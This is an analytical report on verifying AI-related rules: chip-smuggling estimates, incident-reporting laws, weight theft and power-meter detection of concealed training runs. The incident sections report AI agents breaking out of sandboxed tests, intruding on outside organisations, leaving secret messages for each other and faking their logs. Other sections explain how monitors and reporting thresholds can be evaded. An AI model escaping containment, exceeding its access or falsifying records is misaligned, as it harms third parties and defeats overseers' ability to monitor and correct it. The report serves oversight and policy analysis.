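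The researchers then lowered the figures from these cases, because few have been proved in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. They assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and that between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips were diverted. They also counted only about 80 per cent of the overall figure, to allow for inaccurate reports.

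Finally, Epoch AI divided by the share of smuggling that becomes public, for which its median estimate was 25 per cent. It calls this share the detection rate, but the figure combines the detection and reporting rates in the earlier count formula because it covers only public cases.

A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure is about 106,000, half of the Megaspeed figure is 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. Eighty per cent of the sum is about 153,000. The total depends on the detection rate as follows.

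| Share of smuggling that has become public | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random many times. It gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This range is close to the one in the table, which varies only the detection rate, even though the simulation also includes uncertainty about individual cases. Better evidence about the detection rate would change the estimate much more than better evidence about Megaspeed would.

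The main text of *Diversion and resale* gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for that rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The footnote is more likely to describe the model, because 24.5 is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. The median would equal that mean under a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary several-fold. The discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the implied total, which is a quarter smaller at 80 per cent than at 60.

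Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI says that it drew on estimates that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and about 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these crimes better comparisons than drug trafficking because, like chip smuggling, they involve false financial records. It also notes that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, as seems to have happened with Super Micro, so the detected share can be high even if customs officers intercept very little.

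Both arguments are reasonable, but they do not narrow the range much. Tax authorities choose which returns to audit and can demand bank records, whereas an American official looking for servers in Malaysia needs another government's help. The detection rate could also have changed quickly, since investigators started to take chip smuggling seriously only after it had grown. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between 10 and 80 per cent.

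Applying a single detection rate to all smuggling also ignores the size of the schemes. Large schemes should be easier to notice than small ones, because they need more money, warehouse space and people who keep quiet. If a quarter of smuggled capacity has been detected, three times as much remains hidden, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents in the rough calculation. If the largest schemes have already been found, smaller ones would have to account for all of that hidden capacity. It would take more than 80 schemes the size of the fourth-largest on Epoch AI's list, which moved about 5,600 H100-equivalents. China's market might support that many, but if it does not, either a few more schemes as large as Super Micro's remain hidden or the detection rate is higher than 25 per cent.

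### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI made a second estimate using evidence from the Chinese end of the trade. Chinese law does not prohibit selling these chips inside China, so sellers there can advertise, and journalists can find them without help from American prosecutors.

The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 they used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, following CNAS. For 2025 they widened the range to 20 to 200, because fewer journalists had counted sellers. They assumed each seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. One seller had told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another had described a single order of 2,000.

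The geometric midpoints of these ranges for 2024 are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed that only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through sellers, because some companies arrange their own smuggling. This raises the estimate to about 144,000.

The volumes for 2025 were larger. In April the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then brought in more than $1 billion of chips in about three months, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million. Epoch AI allowed for sellers of this size while the restriction lasted. Its second method gave an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

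Two methods, one based on who lost the chips and the other on who sold them, gave similar results. This is encouraging, but the methods could share some errors. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times described may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme, since Super Micro's products were popular with the resellers. The second method, which multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, may also count a chip twice if one seller supplies another and both include it in their sales.

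Serial numbers could help estimate the amount of hidden smuggling. If reporters had photographed the labels on 100 servers in China, and investigators knew which servers had gone through Super Micro's buyer, the overlap between the two sets would allow a capture-recapture estimate like the earlier one for arms shipments. The estimate would be unreliable if smugglers had moved labels between boxes.

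Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging draws from both simulations, giving more weight to the one based on reported cases. The result was about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity, or more than half at the top of the range.

Averaging the two simulations makes the result look more precise than either one alone, because a high draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other, making extreme totals rare. The narrower range is appropriate if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but too narrow if they share some. Someone who did not know which method was right would need a range nearly as wide as the separate ones, starting at around 200,000.

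Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 is stronger than its model supports. The model leaves at least a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 290,000, because the Megaspeed chips may never have gone to China. The weaker claim that smugglers moved tens of thousands of advanced chips is much safer, because it does not depend on the detection rate.

### How other estimates compare

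Grunewald and Fist estimated in a 2025 study for CNAS that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended their estimate into 2025. The figures below are in thousands of H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI compares them.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
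|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103 | 13–599 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159 | 64–419 |
| ChinaTalk | to 2025 | 452 | 194–1,300 |
| Epoch AI | to 2025 | 663 | 294–1,593 |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method of counting sellers and some of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips are smuggled. Epoch AI thinks more of them were recent models, which raises the estimated computing capacity but not the number of chips. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their computing capacity tripled.

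C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, counted only chips it could find in documents. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also searched trade data and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

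These totals are much smaller than the others. At about $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 500 chips, and it is about half of one per cent of the sales alleged in the Super Micro case. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", because it counted only chips that a document named. That method misses servers that smugglers declare as something else. The C4ADS evidence does identify buyers and routes, which the larger estimates cannot do. It is strong evidence that some chips are reaching China, but it gives almost no information about how many.

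Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that several Chinese companies had developed their latest AI models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States does not allow Chinese companies to import these chips. Even if DePue is right, this would not prove smuggling, because the companies may have rented the chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal at the time. None of the estimates above includes rented chips.

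### The licence rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The department considers chips sent to these five countries to be at higher risk of diversion to China. The rule, which took effect three days later, also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of large numbers of chips.

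An exporter must now apply before selling to a company like the alleged front in the Super Micro case, and the agency can refuse or ask where the servers will run. Exporters must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre does not provide them, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

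The Los Angeles shipments would have left more records under this rule, because a "Malaysia" label would no longer have been enough to avoid an application. False documents could still get through, however. The indictment in the Super Micro case describes leases and other records made to satisfy this kind of question, and a licensing officer reading them in Washington may be easier to fool than an auditor in the warehouse. Nvidia was reportedly tightening its checks on servers by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help locate its chips.

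### What a fall in reported cases would mean

If prosecutors bring six chip-smuggling cases one year and two the next, the counts may not be comparable, because the controls have changed so often that the two years may have had different rules.

When the United States loosens controls, some smuggling turns into legal trade. In July 2025 it eased its restrictions on the H20, and demand on the grey market appeared to fall. Any real drop would have come from the change in the rules rather than from greater willingness to obey them. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling had recovered. In December 2025 Washington also began to allow licensed sales of some other chips to China. If 60 of every 100 smuggled chips were of a type that buyers can now get legally, cases might fall by 60 per cent while smuggling of the other 40 continued unchanged.

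Tighter controls can raise or lower the number of reported cases. Under the November rule, selling restricted chips to a Singaporean company without a licence is a violation even if the chips never leave Singapore, so reported cases could rise without more chips reaching China. If reported cases fell, smugglers might have given up or moved to countries outside the five.

Whether smugglers give up depends on the profit. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who risks only the goods can expect to make money if the chance of losing a shipment is below 33 per cent at the lower price, or 50 per cent at the higher. Few shipments seem to face a risk that high, since investigators mostly discover them after delivery. Deterrence therefore has to come from punishment. Sun faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge,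 but that threat is weaker for a broker who stays in China or who, like Chang, is out of reach of American courts.

Recent case counts are especially hard to interpret because of the delay between a violation and a charge. The servers in the Super Micro case were bought in 2024 and 2025, the indictment came in March 2026, and a trial will not begin before 2027. The investigation of Megaspeed had lasted more than two years by December 2026 without a charge. A drop in new cases in 2027 would mostly reflect what smugglers did, and what investigators chose to pursue, a year or two earlier. Sorting cases by shipment date would help, but counts for the most recent years would still be too low until the slower investigations finished.

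The number of public cases also depends partly on officials' changing priorities and on which department prevails when one wants to act and another can wait. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his department had pressed for months to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. House Democrats have since asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

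Researchers can use chip prices in China to check for hidden smuggling without relying on American investigators. If tighter enforcement is keeping chips out, the premium that buyers pay over the manufacturer's price should rise as reported cases fall. If cases fall and the premium stays the same, smugglers are probably delivering as many chips as before and hiding them better. A falling premium would suggest that buyers have found another source, such as licensed imports, rented computing or Chinese-made chips. Reporters have collected such prices from sellers, but only occasionally and for different models each time. Monthly prices for one widely traded server would be easy to collect while sellers continue to advertise.

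## Reporting duties for AI training, models and weights

Laws on AI training and safety incidents rely on developers to report on themselves. A register of their reports may be empty because nothing happened, because the law did not cover what happened, or because a developer withheld a report.

California's state agencies must declare each year which automated systems they use for high-risk decisions. They declared none in 2025 and six in 2026, including systems they should have declared in 2025, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026). Officials may not have recognised their own software in the legal definition, so even an honest declaration of zero can be false.

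### Training runs and large models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

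A missing notification is fairly easy to notice once a model is on sale. Outside researchers can estimate how many operations the model's training took from its size and the data or hardware used, and the Commission can designate a model even without a notification. If a developer keeps the model to itself, only its staff and perhaps the company that rented it the chips may know about the training run.

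The Commission must also publish a list of these models, subject to trade secrecy, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. It does not appear to have done so yet. Outside estimates put dozens of released models above the threshold, so an empty list would not mean that no such models exist. Some gaps would also be lawful, since providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

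The same developers must report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft (The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025)). The Act counts deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure as serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public count of incident reports appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell how many the Commission has received, if any.

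The United States briefly imposed a similar duty. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful refusal can bring a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. The government kept the reports confidential.

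President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Although there are no publicly recorded violations for either 2024 or 2026, a developer that secretly trained a huge model in 2024 might have broken the rule, while one that did so in 2026 could not have, because the rule was no longer in force.

### Incident reports under state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which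 applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report incidents but don't face the fine.

For a company that large, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If its managers thought a failure to report had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, possibly less than the cost of the lawsuits that a report might attract. They would also have to consider the damage to the company's reputation from exposure, which could easily exceed the fine.

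The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

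In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each of the fourth category's conditions. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although public reports did not yet show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The catastrophe condition was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

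On 10 August an official from the emergency office told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About two weeks later, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case that the agents used deception, but they do not settle whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The office later said SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

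The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such breakouts, and none triggered California's law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even if developers obeyed SB 53 perfectly, the register could be empty after a year of such incidents. It would accurately reflect legal compliance but be nearly useless for finding out what AI systems had done.

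The public cannot yet tell whether the register contains any reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be redacted even for legislators (CalMatters (2025)). The emergency office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official list of these annual reports, shows none filed. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

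The law's requirement on internal use is easier to check. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule they propose (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office can notice a missing summary, much as treaty officials notice a missing annual report, but it cannot tell when an incident report is missing because those are not due on a schedule.

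Whether an unreported incident is discovered depends mostly on people inside the company. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest ways to find violations, but think their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew of an incident had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 5 per cent with five. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

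New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No reports are due before then, so the absence of reports in 2026 is not evidence of compliance or violation.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. If all three states' registers are empty in 2028, the New York and Illinois registers would add little to California's as evidence that developers had no serious incidents. An incident that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all three, and a company that hides an incident from one state has strong reason to hide it from the others.

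Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can read a developer's internal logs might find an incident that the developer never reported. If she would find it 60 per cent of the time, and false alarms are rare, a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favour of compliance. That would raise a 50 per cent belief in compliance to 71 per cent. She might find fewer incidents if the developer chooses and pays her. A METR employee told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

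In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself. It also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, widening the range of reportable incidents, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones to 48 hours. Defenders of the existing law see it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the law can supply evidence for later policy, but that California must ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would accept a much wider definition of reportable incidents because the present reports require little more than a date and a short summary.

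### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

Several incidents from 2026 have known dates, so the time during which the public record was wrongly clean can be measured.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests | From April | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Up to four months |
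| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | September, in a Reuters report | Four months |
| Breaches during Google's tests | May | September, when Google confirmed them after press reports | Four months |
| An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia | June | September, when OpenAI told the Australian government | Three months |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Three to ten days |

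The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face could report an attack but not whose agents were responsible. A victim with weaker security might have reported nothing.

OpenAI said it had switched off some safety filters because the test was meant to measure hacking, and had confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI said the incident showed a need for better monitoring during internal tests. Anthropic attributed its own breaches to badly configured tests.

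Neither explanation fully accounts for the delay. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The AI research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but they covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. It is therefore still unclear how much of the delay before July occurred because OpenAI did not understand what was happening, and how much because it knew and carried on.

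This matters for the proposed 48-hour deadline, which starts only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI took about two months to notice that an agent had opened the Medicare files. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and reports it on the last permitted day, a 48-hour deadline would shorten the total delay from 75 days to 62. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That could shorten the time developers take to notice an incident.

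The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because incidents that are still secret have no disclosure date. Disclosure delays also make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose one incident happens every month and each becomes public four months later. At the end of December, the public would know of the eight incidents from January to August and none from September to December. A commentator could easily mistake this for evidence that developers had fixed the problem in September.

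Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose is no more reliable. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate. A developer with no disclosed incidents may have safer models, or it may not have searched its logs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, which later disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewers could not have predicted that disclosure from published policies alone.

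### Copying model weights

An inspector can detect the theft of a rifle by counting rifles, but counting a developer's weight files won't reveal that someone has copied them, because the originals are still there. She would need evidence of the copying or of a copy.

Access records can show who opened a file of model weights and how much data left the developer's network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Copying it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours and cause a surge in traffic that a network monitor could detect. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about nine days, and the traffic might look ordinary. Developers can make slow theft harder by capping the total data that can leave the machines holding the weights.

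Records are less useful against an employee whose job involves opening the files. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Prosecutors said he avoided immediate detection by copying text from internal files into a notes application, converting it to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. He began in 2022, and Google discovered the uploads in late 2023. An AI system could also tamper with the records, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did with some of their own logs.

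If a suspected copy of a model appears in public, the original developer can test how it behaves. One method is to train the original beforehand to give arbitrary answers to a set of secret questions. Suppose there are 20 questions, and an unrelated model would give each planted answer 1 per cent of the time. The chance that it would match five or more is below one in 700,000, so five matches would be very strong evidence that the suspect model came from the original.

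The lack of a match is much weaker evidence of innocence than a match is of theft. If further training would erase the planted answers from half of all stolen copies, a test that finds no match is only about twice as likely with an independently trained model as with a stolen one. General similarities in style are weak evidence in either direction, because many models learn from web pages that contain other models' writing. Outsiders cannot test a stolen model at all if the thief never lets them use it.

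The best-known leaks came to light because somebody published the files. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model would have no reason to put it online, so the absence of a confirmed theft of that kind is weak evidence that none has happened. The absence of known leaks of the leading closed models does suggest that ordinary leaks of them are rare, since leaked files tend to spread.

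A developer might not have to report a theft even if it found one. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring a report of any theft, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models already treats theft of the weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer should report within five days.

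A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, through distillation, which means asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary heavy use if nobody linked the accounts. Anthropic based the allegation on its own account records, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

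In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. No violations were reported, but there was hardly any time for one to occur.

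The rule exempted open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A foreign laboratory can obtain these models openly, so an inspector has no secret transfer to detect. A record showing no illegal transfers would then be accurate, but it could not be used to determine which countries had the model.

### Renting chips through the cloud

A company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. It sends its data to a cloud provider's data centre, trains a model there and downloads the weights, while the chips stay where they are. Chinese companies could generally do this lawfully at data centres outside China until the licence rule of November 2026 restricted large-scale remote use, unless the provider knew the work would support certain military or weapons purposes.

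Before that rule, providers had no general duty to report such rentals. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It never put the proposal into force. The records that exporters must now obtain from foreign data centres show only that a procedure for checking customers exists. A customer can still use a front company, and the undercover emails to company-formation firms described earlier suggest that front companies are easy to find.

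*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that it could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owner. But a cloud company that owns a million chips may rent them to thousands of customers, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to establish who is using them. The paper also compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five included reporting on how computing power is used, and only two would have required providers to check their customers' identities.

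A provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work. Suppose the law required each provider to report only training runs that crossed 10²⁶ operations on its own chips. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100 chips about 290 days. A customer could do 60 per cent of the training with one provider, then move the partly trained model to another for the rest. Both providers could then truthfully report no runs above the threshold.

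## Technical checks on AI compute and what a clean result would show

Inspectors could test a developer's reports by measuring what its chips are doing. No international agreement limits large AI training runs yet, but researchers have designed checks that such an agreement could use. They have also estimated the detection rate of one check, a power meter on a data centre's supply. Embargo monitors rarely know the detection rate of their own checks.

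### Recognising training from power use

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. The data centre's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use also fluctuates when the chips are used to answer users' questions, but usually less regularly, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

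*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an inspector could find this beat with a meter outside the operator's control. The beat drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheated chip can delay them all. A simple search for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent when the beat drifted moderately. The researchers therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a drifting tone. It divides the recording into short overlapping pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and finds the strongest signal that changes frequency only gradually.

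For each amount of drift, the test used 200 simulated five-minute recordings from data centres doing a large training run and 200 from data centres mainly serving users. With the alarm set to go off for 1 per cent of the recordings from data centres mainly serving users, the method detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide. A fairly ordinary meter is enough, provided it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

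A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined each day's results into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Against the strongest concealment they tried, the daily test caught 87 per cent of 200 simulated runs.

In a small experiment on a real chip, concealing a training run also required 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a run that normally takes 100 days would take 193 on the same chips. However, the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and the figure could be different for a far larger run.

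### What a clean day would show

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a data centre is training in breach of an agreement, and the meter then records a clean day. A violator using the strongest concealment would have a 13 per cent chance of a clean day, and an innocent operator a 99.9 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a breach falls to about 1.4 per cent.

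A clean month would lower it only slightly more. Of the 26 or so simulated runs that escaped detection for a day, 25 left a trace too faint for the test to flag, however long it ran.

Alarms would be harder to interpret than clean days. The meter detects a regular cycle, and some permitted work, such as running a large batch of evaluations, also has one. If 5 per cent of innocent data centres did work that set off the alarm, an alarm would raise the inspectors' suspicion from 10 per cent to only 66 per cent. A clean day would still lower it from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The meter also cannot show whether a training run is small enough to be legal, so an alarm would be a reason to ask for records or a visit.

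The 87 per cent comes entirely from a computer model. The part that covers training uses published measurements from data centres, but the researchers built their own model of serving users and have not checked it against real recordings. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand for the grid could also weaken the signal, unless inspectors put a meter between that equipment and the chips.

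Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier experiments that took measurements much closer to real chips. A probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Readings from chips' built-in sensors identified training with 98 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest cases of disguised work. A meter at the edge of a building takes slower readings and sees many chips at once, so these results do not show that such a meter would identify training. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test an external meter with many real chips but do not yet have the equipment.

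A real violator could also use a concealment method that the researchers did not think of. If the true detection rate against such a violator were 50 per cent, a day with no detection would lower the estimated probability of a violation only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The result depends even more on where violators train. Suppose the inspectors' 10 per cent is the chance that a country is training in breach somewhere, and half of violators would use a site without a meter. The meter would miss all of that half and 13 per cent of the rest, or 56.5 per cent of violators overall. A clean day would lower the probability of a breach only from 10 to about 6 per cent. Even a perfect meter would lower it only to 5.3 per cent, so better meters would help much less than finding the other sites.

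### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors can begin by counting chips. Epoch AI's ownership count left about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They take that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit holds only if known owners keep their chips where they say they do. A company could put 100,000 of its traced chips in an undeclared building. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the world's chips to particular sites, though it was looking only for the largest sites. The untraced chips are weak evidence of hidden training, since many could belong to small companies. But even an account that covered 99 per cent of the world's chips would leave out about 200,000, enough for two sites of 100,000 each.

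Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. The chillers at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents resemble those on a hospital or supermarket.

The table shows how detection changes with size. The training times are based on the same chip speed as earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

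| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 megawatts | 1 month | Good, and hiding it would be difficult but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 months | Good if nobody hides it, uncertain otherwise |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | Poor even if nobody hides it |

Evidence for the drop in detection below 10 megawatts comes partly from a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are compatible with a detection rate as high as 53 per cent, so the program may detect small sites more often than this result suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller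 sites.

Electricity records do not help much to tell large buildings apart. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have similarly steady demand.

A site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so it would hardly matter under an agreement that banned only training runs above that threshold. But training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous ability would therefore have to lower its threshold, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites, which are much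 harder to detect.

A state could also split a large run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each data centre would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors would have 20 chances to find a site instead of one, but the extra chances would help much less if the state hid all 20 sites in the same way.

### Data centres under the sea

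In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly train a model in a seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They concluded that the state could supply the power and cooling but would struggle with repairs.

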